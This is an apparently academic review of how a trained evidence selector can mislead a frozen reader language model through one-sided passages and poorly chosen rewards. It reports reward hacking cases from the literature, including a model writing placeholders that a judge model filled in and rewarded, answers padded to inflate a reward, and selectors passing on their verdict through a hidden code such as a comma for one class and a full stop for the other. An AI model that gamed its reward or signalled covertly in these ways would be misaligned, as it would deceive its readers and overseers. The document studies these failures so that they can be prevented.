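The naive reader loses because it gives practically no weight to the possibility of selection. It does not need full knowledge of the rule to do better. Suppose it assigns a 10% probability to the reports having been picked for being favourable, and 90% to their being random. Its probability that the product is good then falls from 0.93 to 0.83, and it rejects the product. A suspicion of just over 2% is enough to bring that probability below 0.9. The effect is large because three favourable reports out of three are rare in random draws (18.5% of the time) and common from a biased selector (81%).

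### Selection neglect in people

People make this mistake even when they know how the evidence was selected. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, paid participants to estimate the average of six random draws from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one draw and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every remaining draw on the side they had guessed, adding draws from the other side if needed to reach three, and left out the rest. Participants had to answer questions that checked whether they understood this rule before they could start.

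Suppose a participant's first draw is 130, they guess "above", and the computer shows 110, 130 and 150. The two hidden draws must be below 100, so each averages 70, and the best estimate is (520 + 140)/6 = 110. Someone who ignores the hidden draws averages the four visible ones and answers 130. A control group saw the same draws, plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden one, so they had the same information without having to infer it. Estimates in the two groups differed substantially, in the direction expected if people ignore hidden draws. For 60% of participants, the typical answer exactly matched either the correct one or the one you get by ignoring every hidden draw.

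Enke then found that many participants could have made the correction but did not think of the hidden draws. An on-screen reminder of these draws cut neglect by about half. Making the visible numbers more complicated increased neglect, although the hidden draws were just as easy to infer. If language models resemble people in this, they would be most likely to forget what is missing when the context is long and intricate, but the experiment can't establish that.

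Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, had already built a general model of a closely related mistake. Their players predict correctly how often others take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. A parameter χ, between 0 and 1, measures the size of the error. After seeing another player act, a cursed player believes

χ × (prior) + (1 − χ) × (correct posterior).

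A player with χ = 0 is fully rational, and one with χ = 1 learns nothing from what others do. In one example, a used car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which it is and, at a price of $1,000, sells only lemons. The probability that a car offered for sale is good is therefore 0, but a cursed buyer puts it at χ/2. That buyer values the car at $1,500χ and buys a worthless car if χ is above 2/3.

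The same formula shows how neglect stops a sender's silence from revealing bad news. In Grossman's example, sellers of boxes that hold up to 100 apples end up labelling them all, because buyers assume the worst about an unlabelled box. If buyers have χ = 1/2, sellers with fewer than about 33 apples leave their boxes unlabelled, and buyers value those boxes at 33 apples when they hold 17 on average. Eyster and Rabin make the same prediction for politicians who can hide their record from voters, and cite a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey in support. Except in one condition of one experiment, every value of χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the data Eyster and Rabin examined better than full rationality did.

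More capable counterparts seem to make selection neglect worse. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' results, and the bias was more severe when those others were more sophisticated. This is presumably because sophisticated investors take on fewer bad projects, so their visible results are more flattering.

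Experience helps people allow for selection, at least somewhat. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reviews experiments on the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder overpays because winning means that everyone else thought the item was worth less. Managers of construction firms did no better in the laboratory than students, but the error typically shrinks as participants gain experience with the game itself. A frozen reader does not learn from experience in this way, however many misleading contexts it reads.

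### How far a context moves a language model

Most research on how language models respond to context measures something broader than selection neglect, namely how easily text moves their answers. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores for this. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)],

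which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities with and without the context. It is zero if the context changes nothing. The susceptibility score is the average of ψ over many contexts, and measures how easy the model is to move on that question. They tested six Pythia models, a family of small open models, on 122 kinds of factual question. Contexts that mentioned the subject of the question moved the models more than contexts that did not. In one model that they examined closely, answers about subjects common in the training data were harder to move.

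The persuasion score has no direction. A reader that goes from 50% to 90% yes scores 0.37, and so does one that goes from 50% to 90% no. Nguyen and colleagues added a direction with their targeted persuasion score, whose simplest version is the rise in the probability of one target answer. The general definition is

W(p(· | q), σ) − W(p(· | c, q), σ),

where σ is the target distribution over answers and W is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest total cost of moving probability around until one distribution becomes the other. The person using the score decides what each move costs. Suppose a model rates a film from 0 to 9, the target is 9, and a glowing review takes the rating from 3 to 7. If the cost of a move is the distance on the scale divided by 9, the score is 6/9 − 2/9 ≈ 0.44. The simplest version would be zero, because the model never answers 9.

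With Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, some false contexts scored high without changing the model's top answer. A selector with access to its reader's probabilities could therefore learn from contexts that haven't yet changed an answer. But neither score includes a standard for how much the context should have influenced the reader.

Later work shows more clearly which habits a selector could exploit, including a readiness to give up prior knowledge. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much weight nine models keep on their own earlier answer after the prompt shows them another value. A Bayesian, working in log-odds, would give the earlier answer a weight of 1 and add the new evidence to it. The models gave it weights between 0.20 and 0.65, and they adopted the value shown in 78% to 100% of trials. All nine gave their earlier answer less weight when the new value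 arrived as tool output, as retrieved passages often do, than when a user stated it.

The position of a passage also affects how much it influences a model. Nguyen and colleagues found that contradictory information had more effect at the start or end of a context than in the middle. In tests on Qwen3, Llama and Mistral models, *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that later evidence generally had more influence than earlier evidence. A Bayesian reader given a fixed set of passages would respond to their order only if the order itself carried information. These effects let a selector change a model's answers by reordering the same passages, without telling it anything new.

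The quantity of evidence also affects what the reader chooses. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) had models choose between two groups after reading records about each. When one group had more records but a lower success rate, the models favoured it in seven of eight settings. When both groups had equally many records, the models preferred the one with the higher rate in seven of eight settings, so they can use rates. This habit of favouring the group with more records would help a selector that fills most of its slots with passages for one answer, whatever the quality of those passages.

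A better test of a reader compares how it responds to true and false arguments. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) asked nine models multiple-choice questions, then argued with them for three turns. They argued against a model's answer if it was right and for the correct answer if it was wrong. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97% of its right answers and 99% of its wrong ones, so its changes of mind are almost no evidence of which side was true. GPT-4o discriminated somewhat, abandoning 51% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones, but its overall accuracy still fell from 56% to 27% when the arguments were misleading.

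Models newer than GPT-4o also change their positions a good deal. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, let them read or talk, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions, and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. Reading political books and essays that they had not chosen, up to 80,000 words at a time, changed between 6.7% (GPT-OSS-120B) and 27.2% (Grok 4) of models' positions on political questions. When the models researched the same topics and picked their own material, the range was 1.7% to 10.8%. The two conditions also differed in other ways, such as how much original text the model read in full, so the gap may not come from who chose the material.

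These results measure how easily models are swayed in general by what they read. A model that changes its position after reading a good argument may be right to do so, and Geng and colleagues had no benchmark for how much it should change. The models also did not have to infer anything from missing information.

Susceptibility also matters when a model stands in for a human reader, for example to train a selector for people without recruiting any. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary prompted model moved towards a naive persuader's side (+0.076), while a simulator with an explicit Bayesian network of beliefs moved slightly away (−0.069). An independent model judged the simulator to be much more like the human participants. A selector trained on the prompted model would learn that crude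 persuasion works.

### Can models update correctly when they know the process?

Current reasoning models can largely do the calculation, so an inability to do it is unlikely to be the main explanation for these failures. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave models every relevant probability in the prompt. The models chose experiments, saw the results and stated how likely each class was. Without a reasoning step, all five models drifted far from the exact Bayesian answer, and by the end the probability they gave to the true class was at least 30 percentage points below an ideal agent's. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout.

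In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it reported made-up results. Once it could run Python code, it came close to the correct answer. A reader's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the conditions it works under, and a reader that must answer with little compute, without reasoning or tools, is the most likely to use its default way of answering.

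Models can also update their beliefs too little. In repeated games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B updated by about the right amount in early rounds and too little in later ones.

The strongest models tested so far are very good at avoiding double counting, a problem close to selection neglect. Three agreeing reports that are each right 65% of the time should raise an even chance to 86% if they are independent, but only to 65% if they are copies of one report. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four models 2,976 such cases, each with two sources and three reports per source, and told them how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other.

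In another test, the models were told to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. The rule itself produces an error of that size, so their answers without the instruction must have been almost exactly right. The instruction helped the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when all the reports from a source were copies. It reduced that model's squared error by 0.030, which implies that its answers without the instruction had a root-mean-square error of at least 17 percentage points.

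A strong reasoning model would probably answer 0.62 if the ten-reports problem spelled out the selection rule. Neither experiment tested this, because no one had chosen which evidence to show. Both prompts also described how the evidence arose, which a reader in a retrieval system usually isn't told. Like Enke's participants, such a reader may be able to correct for selection but not do so.

### Tests that come closer to selection neglect

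A proper test needs a control group like Enke's, which has the same information as the other readers but does not have to infer any of it from what is missing. Any difference between the two groups' answers is then due to neglect. None of the following experiments on language models meets that standard, but each meets part of it.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, removed about half the sentences from the evidence for each question and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o how confident they were. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the evidence was a worked explanation. The removal lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 97% to 77% but its confidence only from 99% to 96%. For GPT-3.5, accuracy fell from 95% to 67% and confidence from nearly 100% to 96%. A reader that assumed it had seen all the evidence would behave this way.

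Much of the gap may be plain overconfidence, because GPT-4o was already 92% confident with no evidence, when it was right 24% of the time. The missing sentences also weren't chosen to favour any answer. The experiment measures insensitivity to missing evidence in two models that are now old. A selector could exploit that insensitivity.

*CausalGame* (2026) includes biased samples in a benchmark where models learn from observations in a game and then submit a design that has to survive. Designs from models acting as agents survived 63.8% of the time with biased observations and 72.5% with balanced sampling. For models that received all their observations at once, the rates were 65.4% and 72.6%. Submitting the initial design unchanged scored 49.0%. Of these results, the difference between biased and balanced sampling comes closest to measuring selection neglect, but a biased sample can also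 contain less useful information, which would make even a perfect reasoner do worse. The difference of seven to nine points therefore combines the effects of poorer data and of failing to correct for the bias.

Auctions test for cursed reasoning, the form of this mistake that Eyster and Rabin described. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of experiments comparing models with people, includes one by Shah and colleagues in which GPT-4 bidders fell for the winner's curse, failing to infer what winning implied about the other bidders' information. GPT-4 is an older model, however, and the experiment did not involve selecting text.

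Finally, current models can disregard evidence they have been shown. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had models judge factual claims, some with conflicting evidence, by first listing the evidence on each side and then giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict on 27 of the conflicting claims, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence against that verdict. Claude Sonnet 5 did the same in 23 of 33 cases. This isn't selection neglect, since nothing was hidden, but it shows that a model can give a one-sided answer even when its context contains both sides. A one-sided answer alone therefore doesn't prove that the selector left something out.

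## How the reward sets the selector's aim

A selector can easily mislead a reader that takes selected evidence at face value, but training will teach it to do so only if that raises the reward. In the example of the ten test reports, the selector was rewarded for getting products accepted. Most developers reward correct answers instead, which removes the most obvious conflict between selector and reader. Some conflict remains, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the reader is as confident as it should be.

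### A selector trained on another model's answers

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, trained one language model, the searcher, to find documents for a second, frozen one. In their main setup, a question passes through five steps:

1. The searcher writes a query. The first query is always the question itself.
2. A search engine retrieves eight documents.
3. The searcher selects up to three of them.
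4. The searcher declares whether to stop. If it continues, it returns to the first step, for at most three rounds in total.
5. The system serves every selected document to the reader, which writes the answer.

The reward, called Gain Beyond RAG, is

GBR(Q) = Acc(G(Q, D_s3), A) − Acc(G(Q, D_RAG), A).

Here Q is the question, A is the expected answer and G is the reader. D_s3 is the documents the searcher selected, and D_RAG is the top three results of a plain search for the question. Acc is 1 if the reader's answer is correct and 0 if wrong.

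This is a plain correctness reward, although its name suggests a reward for added value. The searcher can't change the second term, so that term doesn't affect which documents score best for a given question. Jiang and colleagues also trained only on questions where that term was 0, which cut the pool from 169,615 questions to 70,286. On those questions, the searcher earns 1 when the reader is right and 0 when it is wrong. The searcher gets no practice on questions that the reader would have answered correctly after a plain search, so it never learns to preserve those correct answers.

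An answer counts as correct if it contains any accepted answer word for word or, failing that, if a language model judges that it contains one in other words. This rule agreed with human judgement on 96.4% of samples, compared with only 15.8% for requiring an exact match. But it is lenient enough to accept "either Paris or Lyon" when the answer is Lyon. Jiang and colleagues removed all yes-or-no questions from training because "not true" contains "true". A frozen reader can't learn to hedge, but a searcher could in principle learn to give the reader documents that make it list several candidates.

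The same kind of test failed badly when the answering model was also being trained. In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) reproduced CTRL-RAG, a method whose reward multiplies a containment test by a measure of how strongly the answer depends on the documents. That measure tends to grow with the length of the answer, and an answer that passes the containment test still passes when words are added, so padding tends to raise the reward. After 300 training steps, the model was padding its answers up to the length limit. None of them matched the expected answer exactly, compared with 48% before reinforcement learning. Hsu and colleagues used less data and smaller batches than the original method, and they don't claim that it would fail the same way at full scale.

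s3 itself worked well. With Claude 3 Haiku as the reader, accuracy averaged 58.9% on six sets of general questions, compared with 51.1% after a plain search. Training took only 2,400 examples. The same reader scored 57.8% with documents from Search-R1, an agent that other researchers had trained on 170,000 examples to search and answer by itself. The searcher had trained with a different reader, Qwen2.5 14B, so most of what it learned was probably not specific to one reader's habits.

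It is less clear how much the searcher learned about selecting, because much of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from better queries. When Jiang and colleagues removed the selection step and gave the reader everything the searches returned, accuracy fell on four of the six sets and rose slightly on the other two. Selection did cut the reader's input to between a quarter and two fifths of the length it had without selection.

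Freezing the reader also keeps the reward tied to the documents. When one model both searches and answers, it can raise its score by getting better at using what it finds. In *QAgent*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) observed this late in training and called it a form of reward hacking, because they wanted a searcher that would serve other models. They added a second stage that gave the searcher a reward when a frozen reader answered correctly, plus half a point if the expected answer appeared anywhere in the searcher's own record. The searcher can earn that half point even if no document supports the answer.

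### Four things a reward can pay for

With a reward for **correct answers**, the selector's success depends on the truth, as the reader's does. If the reader only has to name an answer and every mistake is equally bad, their interests coincide, because more correct answers are better for the reader however the selector brings them about. Their interests diverge if some mistakes are worse than others, or if anyone relies on the reader's stated confidence.

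A reward for **answers that a judge model likes** aligns persuading with informing only where the judge is right, and training tends to push the model toward cases where the judge is wrong. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas. The judge received the research question and the abstract of a real paper that had addressed it, and gave a reward of 1 if the proposed idea matched the paper's. At one point the model began to write placeholders such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. In its reasoning, the judge supplied the missing idea itself, found that it matched the abstract well, and gave a reward of 1.

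Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty judge prompts and tested versions of the judge on 177 examples labelled by seven experts. With a single judge, 85% of the rewarded ideas deserved the reward. When two models debated each idea and a third decided, 100% did. This is an improvement, but they used the same examples to choose the design, and a model in training can produce exploits that a fixed test set doesn't contain. The model being judged wrote its own text. A selector that can only quote has fewer ways to fool a judge, though it could still earn rewards for what the judge or the reader adds from memory.

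When the reward is **a user's approval**, the persuasion model has mixed implications. Suppose users can't check answers, and approve with a probability equal to the reader's stated confidence. The selector's payoff is then lowest when the reader's belief is at 50% and rises as it moves towards 0% or 100%, so the payoff is convex in that belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that a sender with a convex payoff reveals everything to a receiver that knows the sender's rule, so in this case the reward does no harm.

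The selector can always move a naive reader, however, to 93% confidence in one verdict or the other, because at least five of the ten test reports must point the same way and it needs only three that agree. If it can find three of each kind, it earns the same reward for either verdict, regardless of which one the ten reports support as a whole.

The reader's confidence is also a poor guide to whether a passage is sound. Hsu and colleagues measured how uncertain a frozen Llama 3.1 8B was after reading each of ten passages per question. It was slightly more certain after misleading passages than after the others. When they selected the passage that left it most certain, that passage was misleading 30.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a random choice. The same rule still improved answers on average, so confidence is somewhat useful, but it doesn't filter out misleading passages, which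 is where a selector could do the most damage.

Users may also approve of answers that match what they already think, which in effect gives the selector a different preferred answer for each user. If users approve only after learning how things turned out, rewarding their approval is close to rewarding correct answers.

A reward for **a designated answer** doesn't depend on whether that answer is true, which puts the selector in the prosecutor's position. Its interests match the reader's only when the designated answer is right. Perez and colleagues assigned answers in this way as a test, and other researchers reward models for shifting a reader's beliefs. A shop could do the same for profit, to get its own products recommended. It wouldn't need new training code, because s3's loop would run unchanged if A were the shop's preferred answer. Whether a "correctness" reward actually rewards correctness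 therefore depends on who supplies the expected answers.

### Why a correctness reward can favour one-sided evidence

Even when the expected answers are right, a correctness reward can favour a context that hides the evidence against the selector's guess. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and both answers are equally common. The selector reads all the retrieved passages and forms a guess, which is right 80% of the time. It can then give the other model either of two contexts.

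A balanced context contains the best passages for each answer. With it, the reader is right 78% of the time, and its confidence is 0.85 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong. (A real reader's confidence would vary more, but two fixed values keep the arithmetic short.) A one-sided context contains only passages that support the selector's guess. The reader then follows the guess 99% of the time, always with confidence 0.95, and its accuracy is

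0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.794.

A correctness reward prefers the one-sided context by 1.4 percentage points. The log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer, prefers the balanced one. When the reader is wrong with confidence 0.6, the true answer has a probability of 0.4, so the average log scores are

balanced: 0.78 ln 0.85 + 0.22 ln 0.40 ≈ −0.33

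one-sided: 0.794 ln 0.95 + 0.206 ln 0.05 ≈ −0.66.

A reader that always assigned a probability of 50% would score −0.69, so by this measure the one-sided context is barely better than no context. The table also shows three other measures. The last one uses the stakes from the ten-reports example (a gain of 1 or a loss of 9), so the reader acts only when its confidence exceeds 0.9.

| Measure | Balanced context | One-sided context | Better context |
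|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78% | 79.4% | One-sided |
| Average probability given to the true answer | 0.751 | 0.765 | One-sided |
| Average log score (higher is better) | −0.33 | −0.66 | Balanced |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.19 | Balanced |
| Average result at 9-to-1 stakes | 0 | −1.06 | Balanced |

The one-sided context is the better choice for a quiz, but it is much worse for a high-stakes decision, because the reader model's answers no longer show any uncertainty on the fifth of questions it gets wrong.

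The result depends on the selector being more accurate than the reader. With the other numbers unchanged, the one-sided context earns more reward only if the selector's guess is right more than 78.6% of the time. A less accurate selector would earn more by leaving the judgement to the reader. A correctness reward is therefore most likely to favour one-sided contexts when a strong model selects for a weaker one.

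The incentive here is also small. Distinguishing a 1.4-point difference from chance would take roughly 7,000 questions with each kind of context, and s3 trained on 2,400 in total. A selector might never learn to respond to the incentive in a short training run. It could in a longer run, or in a short one if it were much better than the reader at guessing.

Some search agents already look for evidence one-sidedly when they start from a guess. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models questions about invented worlds, each described in 19 to 29 short documents. When the user began by suggesting a wrong answer, the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna found any document against that answer fell by 55.5 percentage points, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the drops were 41 and 42 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus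 5 did no worse on either measure.

In these experiments, the guess came from the user, and the same model searched and answered. The results show that a guess can narrow a search and that the effect varies a great deal between models. They don't show that a correctness reward caused the narrowing.

### Proper scoring rules

The log score and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. For the Brier score, suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster states q. The expected score is

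p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest, and therefore best, when q = p.

The share of correct answers is not a proper score, because it depends only on which answer the forecaster considers more likely. The probability given to the true answer is not a proper score either. If the forecaster believes that one of two answers has probability p and reports q, its expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is linear in q, so when p is above 0.5, the best report is q = 1. This is why the one-sided context also scored higher on that measure. *SanSi* (2026) makes the same point about a model that chooses among options, and suggests subtracting the probability the model gave to its chosen answer from the reward. On average, training then follows the Brier score.

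Other rewards for confidence can fail in the same way. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points to two recent methods whose rewards are not proper, so training on them need not make a model's confidence match its accuracy. One of the two rewards a small gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy.

A further problem arises when a model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. It could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of zero and get a perfect Brier score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding the two rewards together:

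R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With honest confidence, an answer that has a chance p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so a better answer always earns more. The log score doesn't work here. It would pay p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.19 for an answer with an even chance and 0 for one that is certainly wrong.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, some with the necessary paragraphs missing. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. With a correctness reward, the model was right 63.0% of the time and its calibration error was 0.37. With the combined reward, it was right 62.1% of the time and the error was 0.03. On six datasets not used in training, the error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training with the correctness reward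 and 0.21 after training with the combined reward. The combined reward therefore improved calibration with very little loss of accuracy, though much of the improvement did not carry over to new kinds of question.

The model in that experiment stated its own confidence, but a selector can influence the reader's confidence only through the context. A proper score rewards the selector for bringing that confidence to the level the evidence justifies. If the selector in the yes-or-no example could pass on only its guess, it would do best by leaving the reader's confidence at 0.8, for an average log score of −0.50. The balanced context still scores higher, because it lets the reader be less confident on the questions the reader gets wrong.

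A proper score gives the selector an incentive to show the reader reasons for doubt, which a correctness reward doesn't. But it doesn't directly reward good evidence. A selector that was certain of the answer would get the highest reward by making the reader 100% confident in it, using whatever passages achieved that.

### When the reward teaches very little

These arguments assume that a selector learns to do whatever its reward favours. In practice, rewards based on the final answer often teach selection poorly, because the reader may need several passages before its answer changes at all. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, proved a limit on how much a selector can learn about any one necessary passage. The strength of the training signal for passage j is at most

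p_j(1 − p_j) × δ_j × P(E_j),

where p_j is the current probability of selecting the passage and δ_j is the most that adding it can raise the reward. E_j is the event that the selection already contains the other passages that make this one useful.

Suppose a question needs four passages, the selector picks each with probability 0.1, and the reader answers correctly only if it gets all four. For any one passage, the chance that the selector also picks the other three is 0.1³ = 0.001, so the training signal for that passage is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.00009. In one set of experiments, where a single model both picked the passages and answered, the share of necessary passages it found soon stopped rising.

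This doesn't protect the reader from persuasion and may even increase the risk. By the same formula, a passage that on its own raises the chance of the expected answer by one percentage point has a signal of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0009, ten times as strong. That passage could be good evidence, or it could merely be worded persuasively. Early in training, a reward for final answers favours passages that work alone over those that form part of an argument.

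In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether such rewards teach selection. They showed models a question, an answer and two nearly identical contexts, and asked which context supported the answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers barely changed how well the models did this. Adding the context pairs to training, with a reward of 1 for the right choice, did not help either.

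A separate training objective worked by directly raising the model's preference for the right context on every pair. It brought accuracy on the selection test to between 85% and 93% and raised the share of software problems that one coding model solved from 28.0% to 30.2%. The trained models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 already did well on the selection test, so a strong selector may not need to learn this skill from the reward.

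Hsu and colleagues found that some trained selectors do no better than always using the search engine's top result. They gave a frozen reader one of ten passages per question and scored its answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the expected answer from 0 to 1. The top result scored 0.4769, and the best possible choice would have scored 0.7288. Two trained selectors, MBA-RAG and CRITIC-R1, scored 0.4765 and 0.4626, and a third, GainRAG, scored 0.4951.

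These failures have more specific causes than a sparse reward. MBA-RAG's reward was based on the reader's answers, but it sees only the question, not the passages, and it learned to pick the top result. CRITIC-R1 learned to agree with a larger model's verdicts on draft answers. Its reward rose steadily in training, but that skill didn't help it rank ten passages for the same question. Hsu and colleagues had also adapted both methods from other uses to compare them with their own. The CRITIC-R1 result is the more useful warning because it shows that a selector's reward can rise without its selections improving.

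### Rewarding the evidence instead

One remedy is to reward the selector for finding the right passages, as Zhu and colleagues did with Context-Picker. Chen and colleagues added such a reward, using questions for which a large model had marked the necessary passages. The selector then gets credit for each marked passage it finds, even if it misses the others. The reward also depends on what share of the selected passages were necessary, since otherwise the selector could earn it by picking everything. On a benchmark of questions about long documents, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 88.9 with the added reward, up from 73.2 with a reward for answers alone.

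The selector's aim depends on what the labels measure, and common relevance labels favour machine-written text. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with machine-written versions of the same content. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels ranked the machine-written versions higher on every dataset, though not always by a significant margin. The other eight had mixed preferences.

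To test whether the labels were the cause, Huang and colleagues took three retrievers that had learned without labels and trained them on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages marked as relevant. Their measure runs from −1, when all the top results are machine-written, to 1, when all are human-written. On MS MARCO, one retriever's score fell from 0.28 to 0.01 and another's from 0.38 to −0.05. Across all datasets, preferences moved towards machine-written text in 34 of 42 cases. In most of the other eight, the retriever had preferred such text before this training.

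This is probably because passages marked as relevant also tend to be more fluent and to use more specific words than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to associate these features with relevance will favour machine-written text. Fluency and word choice explain only part of this, since each correlates only weakly with the retrievers' scores. A selector trained on such labels would favour some passages for reasons unrelated to their truth, even though nobody chose an answer for it to support.

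A relevant passage can also lead the reader to a wrong answer. Hsu and colleagues had two language models judge which retrieved passages were misleading, meaning on topic but likely to produce a wrong answer. Better relevance ranking raised the share of misleading passages in the top ten, from 20.3% with an older retriever, Contriever, to 28.9% with a newer one, bge-m3, and 35.0% when a strong reranker was added to bge-m3.

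## How a selection can carry the answer without the evidence

A selector can earn a correctness reward without giving the reader any evidence for the answer. Once it has worked out the answer, it can signal it through a selection code, which is a pattern in the text it chooses to keep. Researchers have studied these codes mostly in models built to explain their own decisions, where the selected text was supposed to be the explanation.

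### A comma for one class and a full stop for the other

In selective rationalisation, researchers train two networks together. A selector picks a few words from a text, and a reader classifies the text from those words alone. This is meant to make the classification easy to check. If the reader classifies a beer review as positive after seeing only "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", those words should be the reason.

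Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, give a simple example of this failure. The selector passes on one comma from every beer review in the first class and one full stop from every review in the second. The reader learns which mark goes with which class and classifies accurately, although neither mark has anything to do with the beer.

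The objective that the two networks share does not prevent this. In simplified form, they both minimise

E[−log p(Y | R)] + λ|R|,

where Y is the correct class, R is the selected words, p(Y | R) is the probability the reader gives to the correct class, |R| is the number of selected words and λ is the price of each word. The selector sees the whole text, so it can classify the text itself and use the mark to pass on its verdict. The first term is then as low as the selector's own accuracy allows, and the second is the price of a single symbol. Real evidence often does worse on both terms, because it takes several words and rarely conveys everything the selector learned from the full text. The objective can therefore favour the code over the evidence.

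The code works only because the reader is learning too. If the selector happens to select slightly more commas from negative reviews than from positive ones, the reader can learn to treat a comma as a sign of a negative review. The selector then gets more reward when it selects commas from negative reviews.

This code informs the reader that trained with it, since it makes the reader's predictions more accurate whichever class is correct. But the reader relies on the selector's verdict and can't check it, because nothing in the context could reveal that the selector was wrong. A person or a different model that saw the same comma would learn nothing from it.

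Such a code needs only two signals for a yes-or-no answer, and passage selectors usually have many more possible selections than that. Ignoring order, there are 15 ways to choose two passages from six and 4,060 ways to choose three from thirty.

### Penalising the evidence left behind

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, trained the original method for this task (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) on reviews of how beers look and found signs of a code. The method tended to select colour words. Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the networks could have used some colours to signal a positive review and others a negative one. On reviews outside the training set, the reader's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read everything. This example is less clear than the comma, because colour may also be weak evidence of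 what the reviewer thought.

Yu and colleagues then built a selector that first predicts the class from the full text and chooses words with that prediction in hand. This made the reader more accurate but also made a code easier to form. To prevent one, they added a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to classify the text from the words that the selector left out. The selector pays a penalty of

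max(L_selected − L_left out + h, 0),

where the two L terms are the prediction errors of the reader and the complement predictor, and h is the gap required between them. With the comma code, all the real evidence is among the words left out, so the two errors are about equal and the selector pays roughly h. It can lower the penalty by moving evidence from the leftovers into the selection.

The table gives results for selections of about eight words. Half of the reviews were positive, and a classifier that read everything was right 87.1% of the time.

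| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from words left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Original method | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Original method with penalty | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Predicts the class first | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Predicts the class first, with penalty | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Without the penalty, when the selector predicted the class first, its reader was almost as accurate with the selected words as with the full text. Yet the selector left more signs of the class in the unselected words than a random selection did, which is strong evidence that its choice of words encoded the answer. The penalty lowered accuracy from the unselected words by 12 points and the reader's accuracy by less than two. On a set of longer reviews, where people had marked the relevant sentences, the penalty also raised the share of selected words inside those sentences from 68%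 to 86%.

Even with the penalty, the complement predictor reached 73.6% accuracy from the leftovers, far above chance, so the selector still left a good deal of evidence behind. The complement predictor also checks only the leftovers, and a selector could in principle take the evidence and still arrange it into a code. The method would be hard to apply to document collections, where twenty passages may support the same answer and the selector can pick only two. Even a selector that chose passages only for their evidence would leave plenty behind and be penalized.

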